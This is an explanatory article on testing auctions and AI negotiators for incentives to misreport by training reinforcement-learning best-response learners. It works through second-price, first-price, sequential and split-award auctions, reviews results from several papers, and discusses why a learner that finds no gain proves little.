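# Testing AI negotiators for strategic manipulation by training best-response learners

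## What do strategy-proofness, best response and stationarity mean?

A market or a negotiation is open to strategic manipulation when a participant can gain by misrepresenting what it wants. A buyer who would pay 300,000 for a flat but claims to have only 250,000 is manipulating the negotiation, and gains if the claim lowers the price. Economists have long studied which rules reward such claims. More recently, researchers have developed an experimental method for auctions. They hold the rules and the other participants fixed, train an AI agent by trial and error to earn as much as it can, and compare its earnings with those of an honest participant. Judging whether this method also works for AI negotiators requires a few ideas from economics and machine learning.

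### Mechanisms and truthful play

The economic ideas come from mechanism design, the study of rules for making collective decisions among people with private information. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the messages are bids. In a negotiation, they are offers, acceptances and refusals. The mechanism in a negotiation is a protocol, which fixes who may say what and when, and what counts as a deal. A participant's type is its private information, usually the value it places on the good or the cost of supplying it. Its utility is the value it receives minus the payment it makes. For example, a bidder who wins a painting worth 100 to her and pays 70 has a utility of 30, while a bidder who loses and pays nothing has a utility of 0.

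In the simplest mechanisms, each participant sends a single message reporting its type, and the truthful strategy is to report its real type. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is optimal for every participant, whatever the others do. Economists also call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. It requires truthful reporting to be optimal on average over the other participants' types, assuming that those types follow a known probability distribution and that the others report truthfully. A participant may therefore regret its honesty once it learns the others' types, or if the others lied. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out combining even this weaker property with certain others that designers want.

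Many mechanisms in everyday use meet neither standard. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) gives the examples of auctions for online display advertising, search advertising, industrial procurement and radio spectrum. It explains that these mechanisms are used because they are often easier to explain, and because a strategy-proof mechanism can force bidders to reveal sensitive information or to work out a value for every possible bundle of goods.

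It is therefore useful to know how far a mechanism falls short, as well as whether it does. A best response is a strategy that earns a participant the most possible against given strategies of the others. The deviation gain is what a best response earns beyond truthful play:

*deviation gain = max over s of U(s, σ) − U(truthful, σ)*

Here *s* ranges over all the strategies open to the participant, and *σ* is the others' strategies, which are the same in both terms. *U* is the participant's expected utility, averaged over whatever the participant does not know, such as the others' types. The gain is never negative, because the maximum includes truthful play. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the gain is zero for every type and every *σ*. In a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism, it is zero when everyone else plays truthfully, and may be positive otherwise. Much of the auction literature calls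 this gain "IC regret".

### One item, two auctions

Suppose a seller offers one item to two bidders. The first values it at *v*, a number between 0 and 1. The rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a bid of *x* beats it with probability *x*.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garg's lecture notes, *Networks and Markets*, give the standard argument that a bidder should bid its value, *v*. Call the rival's bid *B*. If *B* is below *v*, winning is worthwhile, and a truthful bid wins at the price *B*. A higher bid would win at the same price, and a lower one would risk losing. If *B* is above *v*, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth, and a truthful bid loses. The bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. In the example, truthful bidding earns *v*²/2 on average and the deviation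 gain is zero. The argument does not depend on the rival's uniform distribution and holds for any rival bid, so the auction is strategy-proof.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A truthful bidder earns nothing, because when it wins it pays exactly what the item is worth to it. A bidder with value *v* that bids *x* has an expected utility of (*v* − *x*)*x*, the profit from winning times the chance of winning. This is largest at *x* = *v*/2, where it equals *v*²/4. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 does best by bidding 0.4. It then wins 40% of the time and makes 0.4 per win, for an average of 0.16. Since truthful bidding earns nothing, the deviation gain is the full *v*²/4.

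The size of the gain for the auction as a whole depends on whether one takes the maximum or the average over types. The maximum is 1/4, reached by a bidder with a value of 1, and the average is 1/12 if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Balcan and colleagues mainly estimate the maximum, which bounds the gain for any true type.

The gain also depends on how the rival bids. *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) considers a rival whose value is uniform between 0 and 1 and who bids half of it. A bid of *x* up to one half now wins with probability 2*x*. The best response is still *v*/2, but it earns *v*²/2, twice as much as before. Truthful bidding still earns zero, so the gain from deviating has doubled even though the auction rules are the same. When both bidders halve their values, each is playing a best response to the other, so the pair of strategies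 is an equilibrium. With more bidders, competition pushes bids up. Among ten bidders with uniform values, the symmetric equilibrium is to bid nine tenths of one's value.

A small change to the first-price auction shows the difference between the two standards of truthfulness. Bidders report their values, the highest reporter wins, and the winner pays half of its report, so bidders no longer need to halve their bids themselves. If the rival's value is uniform and the rival reports it truthfully, a report of *r* earns *r*(*v* − *r*/2) on average, which is largest at *r* = *v*. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal, and the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. But it is not strategy-proof. If the rival always reports 0.2, a bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.4 by reporting truthfully but could win the same item for about 0.1 by reporting just over 0.2. A test that used only truthful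 rivals would find no deviation gain, even though a bidder facing this rival can gain about 0.3.

### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

A little calculus finds the best response in these examples. With many items, many rounds or an unfamiliar rival it usually does not, and researchers search for a good strategy by computer instead. The usual framework for the search is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines one by the following elements:

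- a set of states, which describe the situation the agent is in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a number the agent receives for taking action *a* in state *s*
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

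The bidder in the first-price auction faces a very small Markov decision process, in which the state is its value, the action is its bid, and the reward is its utility. In an auction with several rounds, the state must also include what the bidder has seen so far. *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Thoma, Curry and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that fixing the other bidders' strategies turns such an auction into a Markov decision process for the remaining bidder, whose best response is then the optimal policy.

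Reinforcement learning methods find good policies by trial and error, without being given the transition probabilities. The agent plays many episodes, each a stretch of interaction over which it adds up its rewards before everything resets. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. For example, suppose a first-price bidder with a value of 0.8 can bid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 against the uniform rival. Its four estimates settle near 0.12, 0.16, 0.12 and 0, so it ends up bidding 0.4. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, typically by changing a neural network's parameters so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely.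 Ding sets out a theorem that, for processes with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning reaches the correct values in the limit if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

All this assumes stationarity. A process is stationary if *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) and *R*(*s*, *a*) do not depend on the time, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of next states and rewards. Individual results can still vary. The uniform rival bids differently in every auction, but always from the same distribution, so the learner's past experience is a fair sample of future auctions. If the rival switches to bidding 0.5 every time, that experience is no longer a reliable guide. The learner's bid of 0.4, which had been a best response, never wins again, and the best response is now to bid just over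 0.5. Ding uses this property to distinguish single-agent from multi-agent reinforcement learning. A single agent's environment follows fixed dynamics and does not respond strategically to the learner, whereas a multi-agent environment includes other decision-makers, whose policies affect what the learner's policy earns.

Whether a process is stationary depends partly on what the state includes. For example, a price that rises by a fixed rule after every high bid keeps changing, but if the state includes the current price, the probabilities attached to each state stay the same.

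### Incentives over many rounds

Such a price also changes the incentives. In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) study sellers of online advertising who run repeated second-price auctions and use past bids to set the reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell. In their proposed mechanism, the reserve stays at its starting level until someone bids above a threshold, then rises permanently.

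Suppose a version with two rounds has a single bidder, whose value is 0.8 in both. The reserve starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.6 if the first bid exceeds 0.5. With no rival, the bidder pays the reserve whenever its bid is at least that high. A truthful bidder pays 0.2 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, for a total utility of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A bidder who bids 0.5 in the first round keeps the reserve at 0.2 and pays 0.2 in both rounds, for a total utility of 1.2. The deviation gain is 0.4, even though each round by itself is a strategy-proof auction, because the seller uses information from the first bid to set the second reserve. Competition can shrink the gain. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that under suitable conditions, including rivalry between bidders, their mechanism is approximately incentive compatible, meaning that a truthful bidder loses at most a small amount per round compared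 with a best response. In their numerical examples, the seller's revenue is up to 23% higher than with a fixed reserve.

Procurement has the same problem on a longer timescale. Balcan and colleagues point out that mechanisms that are incentive compatible in a single auction generally stop being so when the buyer uses this year's bids to set the terms of auctions in later years.

A definition of truthfulness over many rounds therefore has to include a report's effects on later rounds. *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) defines it for two periods, between which a participant's type may change. The first report affects the outcome and payment in the first period and may also affect those in the second, which can depend on both reports. Reporting truthfully in the first period must maximise the sum of these effects on the participant's payoff. In the second period, truthful reporting must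 be optimal after any first report, even a false one, so a participant who has lied once has no reason to lie again.

Dynamic incentive compatibility extends this to any number of rounds. A mechanism has the property if truthful reporting is optimal in every round when a participant accounts for how its current report affects later offers. *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2018) defines it by working backwards. In the last round, the requirement is the same as for a single-round mechanism because there are no later offers to affect. In the round before, truthful reporting must maximise the utility of that round plus the expected utility of the last, assuming the participant will be truthful in the last round, and so on back to the first round. The two-round example fails this test in the first round because bidding 0.8 yields 0.6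 now and 0.2 later, while bidding 0.5 yields 0.6 both times.

A mechanism can pass this test and still depend on earlier rounds. Mirrokni and colleagues study auctions that keep a running balance for each buyer and use it in later rounds. They require that a buyer's expected utility in each later round be the same whatever its balance, so the buyer has no reason to distort a current bid to get better terms later.

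Dynamic incentive compatibility is weaker than strategy-proofness. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) distinguish two versions, both of which assume that the other participants are truthful. In the interim version, truthful reporting is a best response after every history, on average over what the participant does not know. In the stronger version, "periodic ex-post" incentive compatibility, it is a best response whatever the others' current types are. The stronger version still covers only information that has already arrived, so a participant may later learn something that makes it wish it had reported differently. Bergemann and Välimäki also note that efficient dynamic mechanisms do not in general make truthfulness optimal against every strategy the others might use.

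Two second-price auctions in a row, with no reserve price and no change of rules, are enough to show why. Suppose the rival bids 0.5 in the first auction, then bids 0 in the second if the rival won the first and 1 if it lost. A truthful bidder who values each item at 0.8 wins the first auction, makes 0.3 and loses the second. A bidder with the same values who stays out of the first auction wins the second, pays nothing and makes 0.8. Staying out gains the bidder 0.5 only because the rival's second bid depends on the result of the first auction.

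## How does a learner trained against a fixed auction reveal a reason to misreport?

The calculus used in the earlier examples rarely works for larger auctions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), formulas for equilibrium bids exist only for narrow families of value distributions and auction formats, and numerical methods scale poorly as the number of bidders and items grows.

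Thoma and colleagues train an agent, called a best-response learner, to earn as much as it can against fixed auction rules and rivals. If it earns more than a truthful bidder would in its place, the auction gives a reason to misreport, and the learner's bids show the misreport. They tested the method on small auctions where the best response is already known from theory.

### A sale in which losing pays

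One of these auctions is a textbook sale of two identical items, one per round, to three bidders. Each bidder wants only one item and leaves after winning it. The bidders' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auctioneer announces the price after each round. Suppose two bidders always bid their true values, and call the higher value *H* and the lower *L*. The third bidder, whose value is *v*, seeks a best response.

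Under second-price rules, a bidder earns 1/6 on average if everyone is truthful. The three random values divide the range from 0 to 1 into four gaps, each 1/4 long on average. The bidder with the highest value wins round one and pays the second-highest value, so it earns 1/4 on average. The bidder with the second-highest value wins round two and pays the lowest value, so it also earns 1/4 on average. The third bidder earns nothing. Any given bidder is equally likely to be in each of these positions, so its average profit is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6.

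If the bidder instead loses round one on purpose by bidding 0, the rival with value *H* wins and leaves. In round two, the bidder bids its true value against the remaining rival and pays *L* if it wins. It earns two gaps, or 1/2 on average, if its value is the highest of the three, one gap if its value is in the middle, and nothing if its value is the lowest. The average is (1/2 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/4. No strategy can do better, because at least one rival bids *L* or more in each round, so the bidder never pays less than *L* for an item. The deviation gain is therefore 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

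For example, a bidder with a value of 0.9 faces rivals with values of 0.7 and 0.2. If it bids truthfully, it wins the first round at a price of 0.7 and makes a profit of 0.2. It would make 0.7 by losing that round and buying the second item for 0.2. Losing on purpose helps only a bidder who would otherwise have won the first round, so bidders with high values gain the most. The average gain for a bidder with value *v* is *v*³/3, which is 1/3 for a value of 1 and about 0.04 for a value of 0.5.

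Each round on its own is a strategy-proof auction, and the rivals do not react to what the bidder does. The incentive to misreport comes from the rule that a winner leaves. If the bidder loses the first round, the stronger rival wins it and is absent from the second.

Under first-price rules, a truthful bidder pays its full value whenever it wins, so it earns 0. The best response again starts by losing round one. The announced price is then *H*, because the winner was truthful, and the remaining rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *H*. A second-round bid of *x*, up to *H*, wins with probability *x*/*H* and earns (*v* − *x*)*x*/*H* on average. The average is largest at *x* = *v*/2, where it equals *v*²/(4*H*). If *v*/2 is above *H*, a bid of *H* wins for certain and earns *v* − *H*. The best second-round bid is therefore the smaller of *v*/2 and the announced price.

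Winning round one would never have been better, because it would have cost at least *H* and left a profit of at most *v* − *H*. The difference between *v*²/(4*H*) and *v* − *H* is (*v* − 2*H*)²/(4*H*), which cannot be negative.

To find the average payoff, note that *H* is the higher of two uniform values, so its probability density is 2*H*. For a bidder with value *v*, the payoff is

*∫₀^(v/2) (v − H)·2H dH + ∫_(v/2)^1 (v²/4H)·2H dH = v²/2 − v³/12*

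Averaging over *v* gives 1/6 − 1/48 = 7/48, or about 0.1458. Since truthful play earns nothing, all of this is deviation gain.

### From a game to one bidder's decision problem

To find such strategies without the algebra, Thoma and colleagues first write the auction as a partially observable Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents who each see only part of the state. The state consists of every bidder's type and the history of the auction, meaning past allocations, past payments and any other public information. The actions are bids. The mechanism turns them into an allocation and payments and adds both to the history. Each bidder sees the history and its own type, but not the other bidders' types, and its reward in each round is its utility.

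If every bidder except one follows a fixed policy, the remaining bidder faces a Markov decision process. The state is that bidder's own type plus the history. The transition probabilities average over the rivals' possible types, given the history, and over any randomness in their bids.

The history has to be in the state because it carries information about the rivals. Greenwald, Sodomka and Li (2012), in *Approximating Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information and Multi-Unit Demand*, give a small example with two rounds and one rival, who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type bids high 90% of the time, and the second does so 10% of the time, so the chance of a high bid in round one is 50%. After a high bid, the rival is of the first type with probability 0.9, so the chance of another high bid in round two is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The odds in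 round two are fixed once the state includes the first bid, but they would seem to shift for no reason if the state left it out.

The learner's environment stays fixed only while its rival keeps the same policy. In *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat (2024) trains all the bidders at once and points out that each then faces a non-stationary environment. Thoma and colleagues avoid this problem by training only one bidder.

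### Training the learner

Even a small auction has a very large state space, since types, bids and prices can take any value in a range. Thoma and colleagues therefore use neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar states. Their method is also model-free, so the learner needs only a simulator that accepts bids and returns results. It doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities, and it never has to calculate what a past price implies about a rival's type.

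The method they choose, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, which takes the learner's type and the history and produces the mean and spread of a bell curve. The program draws a bid from this curve and squeezes it into the allowed range. The critic estimates the expected total reward from making a given bid in a given state and then following the actor's policy. The critic learns from auction results, and the actor learns to choose bids with higher estimated rewards more often.

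"Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The actor maximises

*the expected sum over rounds of [ reward + α · entropy of the bid distribution ]*

Entropy measures how spread out the possible bids are, and the number *α* sets how much the spread counts. Without the bonus, a learner that made a small profit early on might settle on the bids that produced it. In the two-round sale, a learner that never tried losing the first round would never find out that doing so is profitable.

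Soft actor-critic is also off-policy, so it can learn from bids that the current policy would not make. The program stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it many times. This also lets it relabel experience with other types, which helps because the learner needs a good strategy for every type it might have, and practising each one separately would be slow. Relabelling works because the learner's type affects only the value it places on winning. The mechanism and the rivals respond to a given bid in the same way whatever the learner's type is.

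Suppose a learner with a value of 0.9 bids 0.4 in a first-price round and wins, for a reward of 0.5. A learner with a value of 0.6 making the same bid after the same history would also have won, for a reward of 0.2. The program can change the type in the record from 0.9 to 0.6, recompute the reward and use the result as a second piece of experience. A bid that was poor for one type may be good for another. This shortcut requires the rivals' types to be independent of the learner's. If high values tended to occur together, a record from a high-value learner would misrepresent the competition a low-value learner faces.

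The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Draw a type for the learner at random and start an auction with an empty history.
2. In each round, draw a bid from the actor, run the round in the simulator, and store the state, the bid, the reward and the next state in the buffer.
3. After a set number of auctions, take a random batch of records from the buffer and relabel them with other types.
4. For each record, compute a target: the reward plus the discounted value that the critic gives to the actor's bid in the next state. There are two critic networks, and the target uses the lower of their two estimates, which guards against overoptimism.
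5. Move both critics towards the targets, then move the actor towards bids with higher estimated value, keeping some randomness.
6. Return to the first step until the set number of training epochs is over, then keep the actor as the learned strategy.

The estimated deviation gain is the trained actor's average earnings minus those of a truthful bidder facing the same rivals.

### Results where the answer is known

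Thoma and colleagues trained learners for 3,000 epochs, usually with 500 copies of the auction running in parallel, and estimated their earnings from 4,000 random draws of all the bidders' types. Some learners faced truthful rivals, while others faced rivals playing an equilibrium. Against equilibrium rivals, the best a learner can do is match the equilibrium payoff.

| Auction | Rivals | Best possible | Learner | Difference as listed |
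|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, one item, two bidders | Equilibrium (truthful) | 1/6 | 0.1654 | 0.0013 |
| First-price, one item, two bidders | Equilibrium | 1/6 | 0.1657 | 0.0010 |
| First-price, two rounds, three bidders | Truthful | 0.1458 | 0.1442 | 0.0016 |
| First-price, two rounds, three bidders | Equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.002 |
| Split-award, two bidders | Truthful | 0.9 | 0.8813 | 0.0187 |
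| Split-award, three bidders | Equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.04981 | 0.00019 |

The first row is a control, because truthful bidding is optimal in a single second-price auction. The learner had no gain to find and earned slightly less than a truthful bidder. In all the other rows, winners pay, or are paid, exactly what they bid. A truthful bidder makes no profit under these rules, so the learner's whole reward is an estimate of the deviation gain.

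In the two-round sale with truthful rivals, the learner found about 99% of the available gain. Its second-round bids closely followed the optimal rule derived above, the smaller of *v*/2 and the announced price. Its first-round bids were further from the ideal of 0, with a typical error of about 0.05. Such errors reduce its gain very little, because a first-round bid of 0.05 wins only if both rivals have values below 0.05, which happens once in 400 auctions.

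In single-round auctions too, small deviations from the best bid reduce earnings only slightly. Against one truthful rival in a first-price auction, a bidder that misses the best bid by 0.05 earns only 0.05², or 0.0025, less on average. The learner therefore has little incentive to correct small errors, and its earnings are a better guide to its success than its bids.

The split-award auction is a procurement example, so the bidders are sellers and the lowest price wins. A buyer can give both halves of a job to one supplier or split them between two. A supplier's type *θ* is its cost of doing the whole job, drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. The first half a supplier takes on costs it 0.2*θ* and the second costs 0.8*θ*, so splitting the job is always cheaper overall. In round one, each supplier names a price for one half and a price for the whole. If twice the lowest price for one half is no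 more than the lowest price for the whole, the supplier that named that price for one half wins one half, and the other half goes to a second round. Otherwise, one supplier gets the whole job and the auction ends.

Suppose a learner faces one truthful rival with type *θ′*. The rival asks 0.2*θ′* for a half, which is at most 0.4. To win the whole job, the learner would have to ask less than twice that, and so less than 0.8, for work that costs it at least 1. Its best plan is to lose the first round by asking for too much. The rival wins the first half, and the announced price of 0.2*θ′* reveals its type. The rival then truthfully asks 0.8*θ′* for the second half, because a supplier's second half is more expensive. The learner can win by asking the same amount, four times the announced price, because ties go to the supplier that has not yet won. This is the learner's first half, so it costs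 only 0.2*θ*. Types average 1.5, so the learner's average profit is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9.

The trained learner lost the first round every time and slightly undercut the rival in the second, for an average of 0.8813. The misreport is similar to the one in the two-round sale. The bidder holds back in the first round, which lets it learn about its rival and weakens the competition in the second.

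Against two rivals playing the equilibrium, a supplier can make at most 0.05 on average. The suppliers with the lowest and second-lowest costs each win one half and make 0.1 and 0.05 on average, and the third makes nothing, so the average per supplier is 0.05. The learner made 0.04981. The difference from 0.9 is partly due to the extra competitor and partly to the rivals' strategies, since a strategic bidder can make far more against truthful rivals.

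A similar calculation gives the optimum of 0.25 for the two-round sale with equilibrium rivals. In equilibrium, bidders offer a third of their value in round one and half in round two. Each item sells for 1/4 on average, and the winners' values average 3/4 and 1/2, so total profit averages 3/4, or 1/4 per bidder.

The figures listed for this run are inconsistent. The learner's 0.262 exceeds the optimum of 0.25 by 0.012, but the listed difference is 0.002. No strategy can beat the optimum on average, and Thoma and colleagues attribute the excess to sampling error. With 4,000 draws, the usual error in this auction would be a little under 0.004, so an excess of 0.002 would be unremarkable, but 0.012 would be more than three times the usual error. Perhaps the learner's figure should be 0.252, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

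A learner can also match the equilibrium payoff without playing the equilibrium strategy. Thoma and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time. Every strategy earns the same on average, so every strategy is a best response.

### Earlier and later methods

Greenwald and colleagues had already used a single bidder's decision process to search for best responses in 2012, but they solved it differently. They rounded values to a grid, simulated many auctions with the rivals' strategies fixed, and counted how often each highest rival bid followed each history. These counts gave them estimates of the transition probabilities. They then found the best policy exactly by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round. (Thoma and colleagues describe the solver as linear programming, but the 2012 paper uses dynamic programming.)

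To keep the number of histories manageable, they merged those that carry the same information. For example, if all the rivals are alike, it does not matter which of them won the first item. A neural network does not require merging histories by hand and can handle continuous bids, but it does not guarantee an exact solution to the simplified problem.

Greenwald and colleagues used the deviation gain to check published theory. For three two-round second-price models from the economics literature, they computed a best response to the published equilibrium. In two of the models, the best response matched the equilibrium strategy. In the third, the equilibrium was also correct, but the best response differed from it because a range of other bids earned just as much against it, which no one had noticed before. They then had all the bidders switch repeatedly to their best responses. In the third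 model, this led to strategies from which a bidder could gain less than 0.01% of its expected profit by deviating. In a three-round version with no known solution, the possible gain was below 0.5%.

Many later researchers have also focused more on finding equilibria than on testing truthful play. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, train all the bidders together, then search a grid of alternative strategies for profitable deviations. They use the grid because a best response found by reinforcement learning gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response*, address the slow progress of such methods when there are many bidders. D'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial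 Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use learning bidders to assess a rule change in a clock auction, in which prices rise round by round. The change substantially altered outcomes because the bidders adjusted their behaviour in complex ways.

Another method does provide an upper bound, and its test cases include the two-round sale and the split-award auction. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2025) divide the range of types into intervals, usually 100, and have each bidder make the same bid throughout an interval. This leaves finitely many possible situations, so they can solve the auction one round at a time, starting from the last. They also prove an upper bound on how much a bidder could gain by any deviation, including those that don't follow these intervals.

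On the two-round first-price sale, their bids came within about 0.01 of the known equilibrium in both rounds, compared with 0.03 in the first round and 0.01 in the second for the soft actor-critic learner. The computation took 22 core hours (hours of work by a single processor core), and a version with five bidders and four items took 176. The method also requires more knowledge of the auction's structure than a simulator provides.

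Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken also applied it to an auction with no known solution. Two items are sold in successive second-price auctions. One bidder wants only the first, another wants only the second, and a third wants both and values the pair at up to 2. In the computed equilibrium, the third bidder bids below its value in round one if it values the pair at less than about 1.1, because it may fail to win the second item. Above that level, it bids truthfully. The proven limit on the gain from any deviation is about 0.00015.

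*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) reverses the roles by fixing the bidders' behaviour and training the auctioneer to find prices at which supply meets demand in as few rounds as possible. That setup measures how well an auctioneer can learn from bidders who do not behave strategically, so it cannot detect a reason to misreport.

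*DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work most similar to the soft actor-critic experiments, but it studies a much longer sequence of auctions. It simulates an advertiser who bids to show advertisements to one person in about 48 second-price auctions on average, against rival bids drawn from a fixed distribution. Showing advertisements too close together makes the person less responsive for the rest of the campaign, so winning now can reduce the value of winning later.

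The nearest thing to truthful bidding here is to always bid what the current advertisement is worth on its own. An advertiser who does this earns 2.82 per campaign. Scaling bids down to 40% of an estimate of that worth raises earnings to 3.68. A planning program that simulates the rest of the campaign before each bid earns 4.33. Bidding strategically can therefore raise earnings by at least 1.5 per campaign.

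Standard reinforcement learning methods found little or none of the gain from strategic bidding. The best of the three that Patard and colleagues tried, proximal policy optimisation, earned 2.97 on average. Soft actor-critic earned only 0.71, far less than bidding each advertisement's immediate worth, even though it won many more auctions. The task is harder than a two-round sale because rewards arrive late, the advertiser sees only a summary of its past wins, and each campaign involves dozens of linked decisions. The soft actor-critic learner was also a standard library version, without the relabelling that Thoma and colleagues added. Anyone who relied on it to test this auction would have concluded that strategic bidding loses money.

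## What does it prove when the learner finds no profitable deviation?

A learner can miss large gains, as soft actor-critic did in the advertising auction. The deviation gain depends on the best of all strategies, but a training run produces only one. If that strategy is *ŝ*, then

*U(ŝ, σ) − U(truthful, σ) ≤ deviation gain*

The learner's advantage over a truthful bidder is a lower bound on the gain from the best possible deviation. If the learner earns 0.08 more, the gain is at least 0.08, apart from sampling error, and anyone can check this by running the learned strategy again. If the learner earns nothing extra, the gain may be zero, or the learner may have missed a profitable strategy. A learner that does worse than truthful play provides no information about the gain, because the gain cannot be negative.

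### Best-response tests in chess and Go

Game researchers met this problem before it arose in auctions, when they tried to measure exploitability, or how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a given strategy, in games too large for exact calculation. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues froze one player and trained an opponent against it, using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. They called the opponent's result approximate exploitability and described it as a lower bound on the true exploitability. Their frozen players included chess and Go agents that they had trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself.

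In Go, the learner found a way to beat the agent however much search the agent used, although more search made the exploit slower to find. The learner exploited the scoring rules used in most computer versions of Go, which count the score without first removing stones that are certain to be captured. It steered the game into positions where the agent passed with a high predicted chance of winning and then lost under those rules. The exploit would have failed between human players, who remove such stones before counting. Similarly, if a learner profits from misreporting in a simulated auction, the result carries over to the real auction only if the simulator reproduces the relevant rules.

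In chess, the learner beat a version of the agent saved after 50,000 batches of training, but found no exploit in versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect the learner never won a game against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from. The null result is poor evidence that these versions were hard to beat, since even with its full search, the agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting the learner from a network already trained on the agent's games against itself, instead of from a random one.

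### Other ways to miss a gain

A learner that tries every action in a restricted set can still miss a gain available outside it. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a first-price auction in which a bidder values the item at 1 and the search covers only bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the rival's bids in four sampled auctions all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. Bids of 0.75 or less never win, and a bid of 1 wins but leaves no profit, so the search finds no gain. A bid just above 0.85 would win every time and earn almost 0.15. If the rival's bids are instead 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the search finds a gain of 0.25 by bidding 0.5, compared with a little under 0.3 for the best possible bid.

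One natural restriction in auctions of several goods is to let bidders bid only on bundles they want. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that in some auctions such bids are never optimal in equilibrium. As a compromise, d'Eon and colleagues suggest giving bidders a short list of standard strategies and letting them depart from it a few times per auction. Allowing departures also helps show whether the list leaves out anything important.

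If episodes end too early, the learner misses gains that arrive later. In the earlier example of a reserve price that rises after a high first bid, the gain of 0.4 comes entirely from the second round. A learner whose episodes last one round faces an ordinary second-price auction and finds no gain. Long episodes are also difficult, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. D'Eon and colleagues recommend choosing opening prices and price increases so that a simulated auction ends within ten rounds. They advise against simply cutting the auction off, because when they tried this, weak bidders could threaten to keep bidding until the cutoff, which forced stronger bidders to give up an item.

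The learner's neural network may also be too small to represent a good strategy. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Beyond Reasoning* when they tested Solly, an AI agent that plays Liar's Poker. In this game, players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. They trained a third player against two frozen copies of Solly for a million steps, using a form of Q-learning with a neural network. The learner won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly. (A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2.) Against later versions it won only about 0.25, and a network with layers four times as large did no better.

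Network size is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The later versions of Solly may be harder to exploit in general, or only for this type of learner, so Dewey and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound. The score still shows that even the later versions have a weakness worth about 0.25 units per round.

### Checking the learner

Giving the learner problems with known answers is one way to tell a weak learner from a sound mechanism. Thoma and colleagues did this with auctions whose equilibria come from theory. Another check is to plant a loophole of known size in the mechanism. The rising reserve price could serve as the loophole. A learner that gains 0.36 of the available 0.4 has captured 90% of the possible gain. The same auction with a constant reserve could serve as a control, because any gain there would be an error.

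Timbers and colleagues ran a similar check in two-player Texas hold'em, using opponents so simple that the best possible winnings were known. They also tested local best response, an older method that searches only a short way ahead and relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker.

| Opponent | Best possible | Learner | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
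| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99.1%) |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 (98.9%) | 5.69 (64.6%) |

The units are big blinds per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Each method missed about a third of the available winnings against one opponent and nearly none against the others. Local best response did well against the opponent that always calls because the method's rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. Beating the random player takes planning over several moves, which local best response does not do.

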